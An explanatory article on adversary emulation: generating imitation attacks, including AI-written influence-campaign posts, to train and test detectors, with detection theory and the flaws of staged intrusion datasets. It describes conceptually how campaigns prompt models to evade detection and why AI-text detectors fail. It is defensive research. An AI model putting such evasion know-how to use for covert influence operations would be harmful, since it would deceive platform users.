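# Emulating adversaries to build defences against AI misuse

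## What does it mean to emulate an adversary?

Adversary emulation means reproducing an attacker's known or guessed behaviour to build or test defences. It comes from computer security, where a friendly team breaks into a network using the methods of a particular criminal or state group to test whether the defenders' alarms go off. People who study AI misuse (fraud, impersonation, covert influence campaigns) similarly run an AI model roughly as an attacker might and use the output to train or test a detector. A detector here is any rule or trained classifier that labels an item, account or program as an attack or as harmless.

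Suppose a social media platform wants to find posts that an influence campaign writes with a large language model, an AI system that generates text. The platform doesn't know which model the campaign uses, has never seen the prompts, and has no posts that it knows came from the campaign. It does have an archive of human posts, and it can run language models of its own. So it generates imitation posts with one of them and trains a classifier to tell these from the human posts. The model it uses in place of the attacker's unknown one is called a proxy model.

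In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) did this with Reddit and Telegram discussions in 17 languages. They picked users who had taken part in at least 15 threads and had a language model write a short persona for each from up to ten past conversations. A second model was then given the persona and a real thread, and told to reply where the user had replied, at about the same length. In one of two modes, it was also given the five most similar threads from the user's past. The researchers then changed long dashes to short ones and curly quotation marks to straight ones, unless the user habitually typed them. They used two openly available models for the writing, with 8 billion and 235 billion parameters, producing 263,594 pairs of human and AI messages.

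Links were still far rarer in the generated text than in the real text (0.6% against 4.2%), and giving the model the user's past threads only raised the rate from 0.3% to 0.9%. A classifier trained on these pairs could learn that a post without a link is probably AI-written, which would mislead it if the real campaign exists to spread links. This kind of trace is called an artefact, because it comes from how the imitation was made and does not appear in real attacks.

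### From threat report to detection rule

Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, define adversary emulation as assessing a system's security by applying threat intelligence about specific adversaries and how they operate. Threat intelligence means published or shared reports on what real attackers did and which tools they used. They distinguish emulation from red teaming, in which friendly attackers think like an adversary and try to reach an objective unnoticed, but without using known threat intelligence. An emulation can therefore fail in a way that a red team exercise hardly can, by misrepresenting how a real group behaves.

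Emulating an adversary starts with reading threat reports about it. To write a prototype emulation plan for a hacking group that analysts track as APT3, staff at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, read the public reports on the group, noted what its tools could do and compiled other ways to produce the same behaviour. An operator could then vary the details while staying close to the group's known habits. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* acknowledges that public reports cover malware and the first break-in fairly well but seldom describe how attackers chain their steps together or what they type once inside. MITRE filled that gap from general red-teaming experience, so even a plan named after a real group is partly guesswork.

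What happens next is clearest in Strom, Battaglia and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics*, who describe exercises on a live section of MITRE's own corporate network with about 250 machines. The cycle has seven steps:

1. The defenders choose which attacker behaviours they want to detect.
2. They find or build the sensors that record the necessary data.
3. They write detection rules, and check that ordinary activity on the network does not set them off too often.
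4. A neutral "white team" writes an emulation scenario containing the chosen behaviours.
5. The red team carries it out.
6. The blue team, typically several weeks later, tries to reconstruct what the red team did.
7. All three teams review the result and begin again.

Repetition matters because a rule that catches the first version of an attack may miss the next. In the paper's worked example, the red team first explores the network with ordinary Windows utilities. Once the blue team can see those, the second scenario has the same goals and mostly the same steps, but the red team uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool that real attackers had begun to favour.

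ATT&CK grew out of these exercises, since both teams needed a common catalogue of attacker behaviour. It has three main levels. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, a technique is a general way of reaching that goal, and a procedure is a specific way of carrying out the technique. *SoK* (Zilberman, Puzis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants to survive a restart of the machine (the tactic, called persistence), creates a scheduled task to do so (the technique), and types a particular Windows command with particular options (the procedure). Sub-techniques sit between techniques and procedures. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The October 2026 release has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Papers from before April 2026 often give 14 tactics, because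 MITRE split one of them, Defense Evasion, in two that month.

Many detection rules detect specific procedures rather than the broader technique. An attacker who wants to learn how a machine connects to its network can run a small program called ipconfig.exe. A rule that watches for that program will miss an attacker who gets the same details from PowerShell, and it will also go off when a technician runs the program to fix a connection. Commercial rules still carry technique labels, which is one reason Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, consider the share of techniques covered a poor measure of what a product can detect.

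Software now does some of the red team's work. MITRE's Caldera platform chooses and runs attack steps by itself from a library of more than 1,700, according to *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025). Atomic Red Team is a library of small, portable attack actions with no planning component. *Red Team Redemption* (Landauer, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) compared nine open-source tools and placed Caldera and Atomic Red Team near the top, along with the penetration-testing framework Metasploit.

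The three levels also apply fairly well to an influence campaign. Making a policy look more popular than it is would be a tactic, and flooding a topic with AI-written comments would be a technique. The procedure would be using a particular model and prompt to write the comments and particular accounts to post them. A detector of AI-written text only ever processes text produced by specific procedures.

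### Training, testing and rehearsal

Defenders use emulation for three different purposes, and a poor imitation does different damage in each.

One reason to emulate an adversary is to produce training data, as in the Reddit and Telegram study. If the imitation is wrong, the detector learns to look for the wrong thing. Another reason is to test an existing detector, in which case a wrong imitation produces a wrong score. Repeatable attacks allow a fair comparison between products. However, Zilberman and colleagues note that some emulation tools run only after somebody has switched off the antivirus software, and such a tool cannot measure how well that software works.

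The remaining purpose is to rehearse a response. Staff practise noticing an attack, containing it and keeping one another informed, often in a virtual copy of their network so that the real one isn't damaged. Rehearsal can conflict with testing. MITRE had its blue team look for the red team only after the event, because defenders who stopped the attack in real time would have lost the chance to find several ways of detecting it. A crude imitation is also good enough for rehearsal, since a team can learn whom to contact in an emergency from an attack that no real group would mount. Fidelity, meaning how closely an imitation matches the real attack, therefore matters mainly for training data and tests, and the discussion below leaves rehearsal out.

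### What the defender has to guess

Threat reports on AI misuse are usually less detailed than those on network intrusion, so the defender has more to fill in. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) describes a plausible attacker for one case, astroturfing, which means faking widespread support for or opposition to a product, policy or idea. This attacker has a definite stance to push on a controversial topic, takes low-effort steps to make the posts look real, and never releases the model that generates them. To imitate this attacker, a defender has to decide at least seven things: the base model, any fine-tuning, the prompts, the context given to the model, the editing afterwards, the target and the volume.

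The obvious unknown is which base model the adversary uses, and there may be no single right answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, and says that attackers may switch models at different points in their work.

Fine-tuning means giving a model further training on a chosen set of examples, such as real posts from one platform. It is cheap and changes the model's style a great deal. Dawkins and colleagues tuned four models on 800 or 2,000 tweets each, which cost between 3 cents and $26 and took between ten minutes and three hours. They measured the gap between AI and human tweets on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every AI tweet has more of some feature than every human one. For emojis, the untuned GPT-4o scored 0.92 and the tuned version 0.05. A defender who guessed the base model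 correctly but skipped the tuning would therefore train a detector to rely on a difference in emoji use that tuning almost removes.

An attacker's prompts are harder to guess than they look, because researchers and attackers want different things from a prompt. Many studies have a model paraphrase human posts, which makes the experiment clean because the human and generated posts cover the same topics. Dawkins and colleagues doubt that an astroturfer would pay for three rounds of paraphrase to get one tweet, and they also try asking for ten variations on an example, or for a post written from only a topic and a stance. Real prompts can contain instructions that an outsider would not think of. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, very likely of Russian origin, whose operators wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign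 that they were Russian.

Context is whatever else the model receives, such as the thread it is replying to, a persona or a user's old messages. Two campaigns with the same model and instruction can produce rather different text if only one supplies this material. Post-editing is everything done to the text between the model's output and the published post. Trokhymovych and colleagues changed only dashes and quotation marks, and deliberately left out heavier methods of making text look human. Attackers might edit more or less than this, depending on how patient or careless they are.

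The target covers platform, topic, language and audience. The accounts banned by OpenAI wrote for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, where posts differ considerably in length and tone. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes likely inauthentic accounts on X that posted AI-written comments blaming data centres for rising electricity prices, next to links to genuine news stories. The imitation messages on Reddit and Telegram, by contrast, mostly lacked links.

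Finally, volume is the number of posts and how the attacker spreads them over accounts and time. In one case OpenAI found an operator generating short comments in batches, which accounts on X and Telegram then posted. Volume matters most to a detector that judges accounts. Trokhymovych and colleagues score an account by averaging the scores of its messages, and an average over three hundred posts is much steadier than an average over three. If an attacker spreads the same three hundred posts evenly over a hundred accounts, the defender has only three posts per account to average.

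An imitation can be good on one of these dimensions and poor on another. The Reddit and Telegram messages closely imitate individual users but come from untuned models, whereas Dawkins and colleagues used tuned models to generate tweets that imitate no particular person. It makes little sense to call either more faithful overall, so a claim about fidelity has to be about a specific feature.

### Scoring a detector

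A detector usually gives each item a score and raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold the defender sets. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that do. Anyone with real harmless activity from the right platform can measure the false-positive rate, but measuring the true-positive rate requires attacks. A defender who has only imitations measures how often those trigger an alarm and hopes that real attacks would do so about as often.

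Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other, so researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless item, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Trokhymovych and colleagues tested classifiers on their own imitation messages, and the best one had an AUC of 0.97. The same classifier had an AUC of 0.71 on posts from real AI-run Twitter accounts. A detector can also have a high AUC and still perform badly at low false positive rates. Suppose 3% of harmless posts score above every attack and the other 97% score below every attack. The AUC is 0.97, but a defender who can accept only 1% false positives will catch no attacks.

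Low false-positive rates matter because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 is a bot, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 accounts there are 100 bots, of which the detector flags 95. There are also 99,900 people, of whom it flags 999. Of the 1,094 flagged accounts, about 9% are bots. In general, with *b* for the share of accounts that are bots,

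share of flagged accounts that are bots = (*b* × true-positive rate) / (*b* × true-positive rate + (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument for network security, with less favourable numbers. Axelsson assumes a small installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and the person on duty soon stops checking them.

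In the bot example, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of real bots among flagged accounts from 9% to 49%, while a perfect true-positive rate would barely change it. Poor imitations can lower that share. If the detector catches 95% of the imitation bots but only 50% of the real ones, the share falls from 9% to about 5% and half the real bots go undetected. Testing on more of the same imitations won't reveal the problem, because the detector will still catch 95% of them.

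## When should training on imitation attacks carry over to real ones?

A detector that catches 95% of imitation attacks and only 50% of real ones may be failing for either of two reasons. Real attacks may look so much like harmless activity that any detector would miss many of them, even one trained on the attacker's own output. Or the imitation may be inaccurate, so the detector has learned to look for things real attacks don't contain. A better imitation fixes only the second problem.

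Matched-data accuracy, the accuracy of a detector trained on output from the same generator it must detect, helps to separate errors caused by the imitation from other errors. Errors that remain with matched data come from the similarity between attacks and harmless items, or from a weak detector. If a detector of the same design does worse after training on a proxy's output, the extra errors come from the imitation. Separate theory covers each kind of error.

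### The limit under perfect emulation

Suppose the defender knows exactly how likely a human and the campaign's model each are to write any given post. The total variation distance (TV) between these two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of posts. For example, TV is 0.2 if some set contains 60% of the campaign's posts and 40% of the human ones, and no other set has a larger difference. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the two sources never produce the same post.

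A detector in effect picks out a set of posts to flag, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches at most 21% of the AI posts. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on the AUC. At each false-positive rate *x*, the true-positive rate is at most *x* + TV, and never more than 1. The area under that line gives

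AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

When TV is 0.2, the AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. The bound is tight, since for any distribution of human text there is a machine distribution on which some detector reaches it exactly. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the same limit in terms of errors. If half of all texts are AI-written, the best possible detector misclassifies ½(1 − TV) of all texts, or 40% when TV is 0.2.

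This limit applies to every detector, whatever its training data, even if the defender has stolen the attacker's model, prompts and entire output. Longer texts often raise the limit, and Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues proved in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that pooling independent posts from one account pushes TV towards 1, provided the two sources differ at all.

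Nobody knows how large TV is for a real campaign. It is extremely hard to estimate directly because there are far more possible texts than any sample could cover. Sadasivan and colleagues tried to estimate it for GPT-2, a 2019 model, by sorting its vocabulary into five groups and comparing sequences of groups. Text from larger versions of the model was closer to human text, but sorting words into five groups discards most of the information a detector could use.

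Detector scores give a lower bound on TV, but no upper bound. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a detector with accuracy *a* on equal numbers of human and AI texts shows that TV is at least 2*a* − 1, while a poor score may only mean that the detector is poor. The AUC also gives only a lower bound. In the Reddit and Telegram study, the AUC of 0.97 on imitation messages means that TV between those messages and the human ones is at least 0.75. The AUC of 0.71 on real Twitter bots is compatible with any TV above about 0.24. The real bots may be harder to detect, or the imitation may be wrong for them, and we can't tell which from these two scores. Training a detector on posts from the Twitter bots themselves would help to distinguish these explanations.

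### From laboratory error to real error

Domain adaptation is the machine-learning problem of training a classifier on one collection of data (the source) when it has to work on another (the target). In adversary emulation, the source is the imitation attacks plus the harmless items the defender collected, and the target is the real attacks plus the harmless activity around them. Any difference between source and target is a distribution shift.

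Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that holds for every detector in a given class, such as all neural networks of one design. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, it is

error in use ≤ laboratory error + ½*d* + λ.

The laboratory error is the share of items the detector gets wrong in the defender's own data, which is easy to measure.

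The divergence *d* measures how much the disagreement between detectors in the class can differ between the laboratory data and the real data. Any two detectors disagree on some fraction of the items in each collection, and *d* is twice the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. A flaw in the imitation that no detector in the class can pick up does not increase *d*.

λ is the error of the best joint classifier, meaning the detector with the lowest total error when its error rates on the laboratory data and the real data are added together. It is small if a single rule works well on both. Suppose instead that the imitation posts are polished and the human posts in the archive are sloppy, while the real campaign tells its model to make typos and the platform's actual users write carefully. No rule based on polish can work on both collections, and if polish is all the detectors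 can measure, λ is large.

The proof is short. Call the best joint classifier *h*\*.

1. Whenever a detector is wrong about a real item, either *h*\* is wrong about it too or the two disagree. The detector's error in use is therefore at most the error of *h*\* in use plus their rate of disagreement in use.
2. That rate is at most ½*d* higher than their rate of disagreement in the laboratory.
3. Two detectors can only disagree about an item if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement in the laboratory is at most the sum of their laboratory errors.

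Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of *h*\* making up λ.

Training on imitations should therefore carry over when the detector does well on the imitations, the detectors in its class behave similarly on both collections, and a single rule can work well on both. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a detector can do far better than its bound guarantees.

### An example with two features

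Suppose a detector can check for only two features. One is an artefact of the defender's prompt, such as odd formatting. The other is core to the attack, such as a link to the site the campaign promotes.

| Feature | Imitation attacks | Real attacks | Harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | 99% | 2% | 1% |
| Core feature | 70% | 70% | 5% |

The next table compares a rule that flags the artefact with a rule that flags the core feature. The error rates apply when half the items are attacks.

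| Rule | Imitations caught | Real attacks caught | False-positive rate | Laboratory error | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the artefact | 99% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 49.5% |
| Flag the core feature | 70% | 70% | 5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

A defender with only laboratory data would choose the artefact rule, which turns out to be hardly better than tossing a coin.

Letting the training procedure use both features doesn't help. If the features occur independently within each column, items with the core feature but not the artefact make up 0.7% of imitations and about 5% of harmless items. The most accurate laboratory rule therefore treats these items as harmless and ignores the core feature entirely. However, 69% of real attacks have the core feature without the artefact.

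TV between real attacks and harmless items is 0.65 in this example, so no detector using these features can have an error below 17.5%. The core rule reaches that limit, and training on real attacks would have found that rule. The artefact rule's error is 49.5%, of which 17.5 points are due to the similarity between real attacks and harmless items and the other 32 to the wrong imitation.

The domain-adaptation bound would have ranked the worse of this defender's two rules first. With the two rules as the whole class, ½*d* is about 19%, because they disagree on about 18% of laboratory items and 38% of real ones, and λ is 35%. The bound is then 55% for the artefact rule, which is the worse one, and 72% for the core rule. Both figures are valid, but *d* and λ are the same for every detector in the class, so ranking detectors by the bound just ranks them by laboratory error.

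Something very similar happens with real models. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on articles that GPT-4o wrote when simply asked for a Wikipedia article with a given title. The detector scored 100% on other articles produced this way. It scored 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, on text that GPT-4o wrote for tasks Wikipedia editors actually use it for, such as summarising an article or drafting a paragraph from retrieved sources. The detector relied heavily on marks such as "==" and "#", which format section headings.

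The same model wrote both sets of text, so the failure came from the prompts and context. A detector trained and tested on the realistic text reached 90.7% accuracy, so at most 9 points of the 50-point drop are due to similarity and about 40 to the wrong imitation. That detector also scored 92.8% on the simple articles, so training carried over only from realistic text to simple articles. The gap varies a lot by language. In Vietnamese, the detector trained on simple articles still scored 75.8% on realistic text, compared with 82.8% for one trained on realistic text. Artefacts are also an old problem in network security, where staged traffic from 1999 contained them.

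### Which features have to be right

An imitation needs to match real attacks on the features the detector uses. The core rule in the example works equally well whether all of the imitations contain the artefact or none do. But the training procedure determines which features the detector uses, based on what best separates the laboratory data. A defender can look for artefacts and remove them before training, or inspect the detector afterwards as Quaremba and colleagues did.

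Removing the artefact from only some of the imitations can still help. If it appears in 90% of them instead of 99%, the most accurate rule in the laboratory becomes one that flags any item with either feature. Laboratory error rises from 1% to 4.5%, but error in use falls from 49.5% to 17.7%. A defender who looked only at the laboratory score would think the change had made detection worse.

The harmless data must be realistic too. Suppose the defender's archive comes from a different platform, and the core feature appears in 5% of harmless items in the archive but 20% of those the detector sees in use. The false-positive rate is then four times as high in use. If 1 item in 1,000 is an attack, the share of flagged items that are attacks falls from 1.4% to 0.35%, even though the attacks and their imitations haven't changed. Harmless data can also contain artefacts. If all the human posts date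 from before 2022 and the imitations are new, a detector may learn to treat any mention of recent events as a sign of AI.

Schnell describes an experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of them. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. The essays that all seven detectors flagged were unusually predictable to a language model, and several early detectors used predictability as a sign of AI. Jiang and colleagues built detectors specifically for Graduate Record Examination essays, using human essays from that setting. They reported near-perfect detection of ChatGPT's essays and no evidence of a disadvantage for non-native writers. The two studies used different detectors and essays, but their results fit the view that harmless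 data should come from the population the detector will judge.

Better data can't remove all such errors, because some people write like the model. Garland shows that a detector's false-positive rate for any group of writers is at least its true-positive rate minus the total variation distance between that group's writing and the AI text. If that distance is 0.3, a detector that catches 80% of AI texts must flag at least half of the group's texts. If an archive leaves these writers out, tests on it won't reveal the problem before the detector is in use.

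### Where the theory stops

A defender usually can't measure two of the quantities in the bound, the divergence and λ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell laboratory items from real ones, which doesn't require knowing which items are attacks. A platform has plenty of unlabelled activity, but if 1 item in 1,000 is an attack, replacing every real attack with something completely different would change the frequency of any feature by at most 0.1 percentage points. The test can therefore reveal unrealistic harmless data, but almost nothing about whether the imitation attacks are realistic. Checking those requires a sample of confirmed real attacks, and defenders usually imitate attacks because they don't have one. Estimating λ also requires labelled real data.

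A cleverer training method can't make up for the missing labels either. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without labelled examples from the target, a small divergence alone can't guarantee success, and neither can the mere existence of a classifier that works well on both collections. This holds even if identical items always have the same label in both. If real activity includes items unlike anything in the laboratory, they could be attacks or harmless, and the laboratory data would be the same either way.

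Some methods try to shrink the divergence by using only features that look alike in both collections. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows that this can backfire when attacks are more common in one collection than in the other. Suppose half the laboratory items are attacks, compared with 0.1% of real items. If the chosen features are distributed identically in both, the detector flags the same share of items in each, so its error rates on the two collections must add up to at least 49.9%.

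The bounds are also loose. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) surveyed 25 of them and found that 22 contain a term nobody can estimate without labelled target data or further assumptions. They also computed four bounds for neural networks that classified handwritten digits and X-rays. All four were above 100% error, so they guaranteed nothing. Some became useful when the researchers used part of the training data to tighten them, but under favourable conditions, in which every kind of target item could also occur in the source.

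A newer approach bounds the error of one specific detector. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) describes a search for a second model, the critic, that agrees with the detector on laboratory data and disagrees with it as much as possible on unlabelled real data. If even the best critic can't disagree much, the detector's error in use is probably low. But Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that the earlier search methods can miss the critic that disagrees most, which makes the error bound too low. Their method found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested.

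The critic method also assumes that the truth is no worse for the detector than the worst critic in the class. That is reasonable for X-rays from a new hospital, because nobody chose them to fool the detector, but an attacker may choose attacks for that purpose. In strategic classification, people change their behaviour in response to a classifier, and *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) notes that the resulting shift depends on the deployed model. The domain-adaptation bound still holds for whatever the attacker does, but a divergence measured before deployment may describe attacks that the attacker has since abandoned.

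Some features are harder for attackers to abandon than others. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a bank that predicts who will repay a loan. Income affects repayment directly, whereas education may predict it only because both depend on social background. If a classifier uses education, applicants can game it by changing their education without becoming more likely to repay. A classifier that uses only causes of repayment has a bounded error however applicants adapt, but it ignores some useful information.

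The parallel with misuse is imperfect, since a scammer who adapts doesn't turn into an honest user. But what the attacker gives up by adapting matters in much the same way. An attacker can remove odd formatting without giving up anything. If the core feature is a link to the site the campaign promotes, an attacker who cuts its frequency from 70% to 35% halves the share of attacks that the core rule catches, but has to leave the link out of half the posts that would have carried it.

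## How did detectors built on staged attacks perform in real networks?

Computer security researchers have trained and tested detectors on staged attacks since the 1990s. Others have checked such detectors outside the laboratory, where they usually perform much worse. It is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from the attacks being staged, because few of those who checked had labelled examples of real attacks.

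### A simulated air force base

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran two large tests of intrusion detection systems, which monitor networks or computers for signs of an attack. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, sponsored the tests. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes how the laboratory built an isolated network for a fictional air force base. Software simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to other machines. The laboratory matched the amount of traffic, the mix of services and the daily pattern of activity to measurements from a real base. It then launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types against four computers and a router.

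Because the traffic was staged, the laboratory could attack machines without disrupting a working base and share the recordings without exposing anyone's email. Eight research groups entered 18 systems. They had three weeks of training data, then had to find the attacks in two more weeks of unlabelled data. With no more than 10 false alarms a day, the best system in each attack category caught on average 72% of the older attacks that made no attempt to hide, but only 19% of the new attacks. The recordings became the field's standard public benchmark.

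McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) criticised the exercise, focusing mostly on the 1998 round. The main complaint was that the laboratory had published no evidence that a system would raise false alarms about as often on the simulated traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of malformed and odd-looking data unrelated to attacks, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included it. The simulated base also seemed to have too little traffic, averaging perhaps a few tens of kilobits per second, compared with about 500 for a single university building with about 100 workstations.

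The laboratory also ran similar numbers of attacks in each of its four categories (between 34 and 114), although in practice probes, which scan a network for weaknesses, are by far the most common. In the test phase, 45 attacks hit one computer and 28 hit another. An entrant could therefore have reduced false alarms by ignoring most of the network, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

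The laboratory had adjusted the words in the 1999 test's mail, remote logins and file transfers until the Air Force's keyword-based detection system would raise about as many false alarms as it did in operation. This made the traffic realistic for a detector that reads keywords, but not necessarily for one that uses other features. Lippmann and colleagues warned that false-alarm rates from the test might not hold on any working network. McHugh left open whether the flaws had changed the results.

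### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, settled much of that question with a detector that they designed so that it could not work. It looks only at packets (the small units in which networks carry data) that open a connection to a machine inside the base, and it reads a single byte of each. During training it lists the values that this byte takes. Afterwards it raises an alarm, at most once a minute, when the byte has a value that isn't on the list.

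The best version read the third of the four bytes in the sender's internet address. It found 79 (45%) of the 177 attacks that left evidence in the recordings, with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the original evaluation found 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, and the rules allowed them up to 100 false alarms.

To find out why it worked, Mahoney and Chan compared the simulated traffic with traffic from the main server of a university computer science department.

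| Feature of incoming traffic | Different values in the simulation | Different values in real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Client addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live counter | 9 | 177 |
| Window size when opening a connection | 7 | 523 |
| Browser or other program requesting a web page | 5 | 807 |

The real sample was about four times as large, which explains only a small part of these differences. Half of the 29 simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic, and almost no new ones appeared after that. In the real traffic, more than half of the addresses first appeared in the second half of the recording. An unfamiliar address was therefore rare in the simulation and often meant an attack, while on a real public web server it means a new visitor.

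The attack packets also differed from the background traffic in a way unrelated to the attacks. Their time-to-live counter, which each router on a packet's path reduces by one, was often one lower. Mahoney and Chan attribute this to the laboratory's use of different physical machines to generate attacks and background traffic, even where both carried the same address. A detector that used the counter was partly learning which machine had sent a packet.

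They then mixed the simulated traffic with an equal number of hours of real traffic, shifting the timestamps so that the university server seemed to be part of the base. The detector that used the third address byte now found no attacks and raised no false alarms. It flags every value it hasn't seen before, so the mixed training data must have contained every value that appeared later. A version that used the first address byte still found four attacks, all of a type called neptune, which forges sender addresses from unassigned blocks. Those addresses come from the attack itself, so they were still unusual after the mixing.

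### Mixing real traffic into the simulation

Mahoney and Chan proposed mixing in real traffic as a general remedy. It works because the mixture contains every value from either source, so a simulation with 29 addresses becomes about as varied as the real traffic added to it. They tried it on five more serious detectors, four of which they had developed themselves. For each detection, they judged whether the feature that triggered it plausibly belonged to the attack. For example, they counted a strange sender address as plausible evidence of password guessing on a private service, but not of an attack on a public web server.

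One of the detectors, LERAD, found 87 attacks in the simulated traffic at 100 false alarms, and 56% of these detections were plausible. In the mixed traffic it found 30, of which 83% were plausible. The plausible share rose for all five detectors, but LERAD's plausible detections fell from 49 to 25. Some of the attacks may be harder to find among varied traffic. LERAD may have missed others because the university's traffic contained attacks of its own, which a detector would learn to treat as normal. Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests in that traffic.

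Mixing can repair only the features that the real traffic contains. The university server received no telnet traffic (an old form of remote login), so artefacts in the simulated telnet sessions would have remained. The real traffic also went to only one machine, and Mahoney and Chan had to alter some detectors or addresses so that the detectors couldn't tell real traffic from simulated traffic. They used traffic from one university, and privacy rules usually prevent others from obtaining such recordings to repeat the test.

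The attacks were still staged, but Mahoney and Chan thought the laboratory had mostly got them right, since nearly all of them ran published attack code. An exception was smurf, which the laboratory simulated with faulty checksums that a real smurf attack would not have. Their experiment therefore gives strong evidence that unrealistic harmless traffic inflated the detectors' scores, but it doesn't measure how many real attacks the detectors would catch.

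### Newer datasets

Most public data for building these detectors still comes from test networks. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a review of 89 datasets published up to 2023, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) give two reasons: recordings of real networks contain private information, and even experts struggle to label them because an infected computer also produces harmless traffic. They also cite work by Catillo and colleagues, who found that many staged denial-of-service attacks, which try to overload a machine, either would have failed or assumed an unrealistic configuration.

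The harmless traffic in newer datasets still looks different from real traffic. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann, 2021) compared three synthetic datasets with traffic from two real networks, an Australian internet provider's and a university's, on nine features such as the duration and size of connections. The two real networks resembled each other on most features despite serving very different users. The synthetic datasets also resembled each other, but they differed clearly from the real networks. This is a good reason to expect detectors built on synthetic data to perform worse in real networks, although it doesn't show how much worse.

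Researchers have mostly measured the effect on detection by training on one dataset and testing on another. They often report the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are real. Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested seven models on four datasets. On UNSW-NB15, the four models that learned from labelled attacks all scored above 90% when trained on part of that dataset and below 10% when trained on any of the other three, even though the group that made UNSW-NB15 had also made two of those three. Layeghy and Portmann trace the failures mainly to a few features that were almost enough to tell attacks from normal traffic in one dataset but not in another.

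They also found that swapping the training and test datasets could greatly change the result. One model scored 95% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, but 5% the other way round. The share of attacks in each dataset can explain much of this difference. Attacks make up 99.6% of BoT-IoT, so a detector that flags everything has an F1 score of nearly 100% there. Attacks make up only 4% of UNSW-NB15, where the same detector scores about 8%.

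Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*. One model classified 95% of items correctly within UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% within a second dataset, TON_IoT. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, its accuracy was 38% in one direction and 40% in the other. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two datasets shared only seven features and the within-dataset tests used many more. A simpler model was 78% accurate in one direction, but its other scores imply that it flagged almost every item as an attack in a dataset where about 78% were attacks.

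Removing a known artefact may only lead a detector to rely on a related one. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained four small detectors on traffic from one industrial test network and tested them on traffic from two others. Earlier researchers had found that detectors could score well using only the port number, which identifies the program a message is for. Hakim and colleagues therefore replaced the port numbers with four broad categories, but the two best detectors came to rely on the categories instead. Among attacks, the most influential category was 96 times as common in the training network as in one of the other networks, and 435 times as common as in the other.

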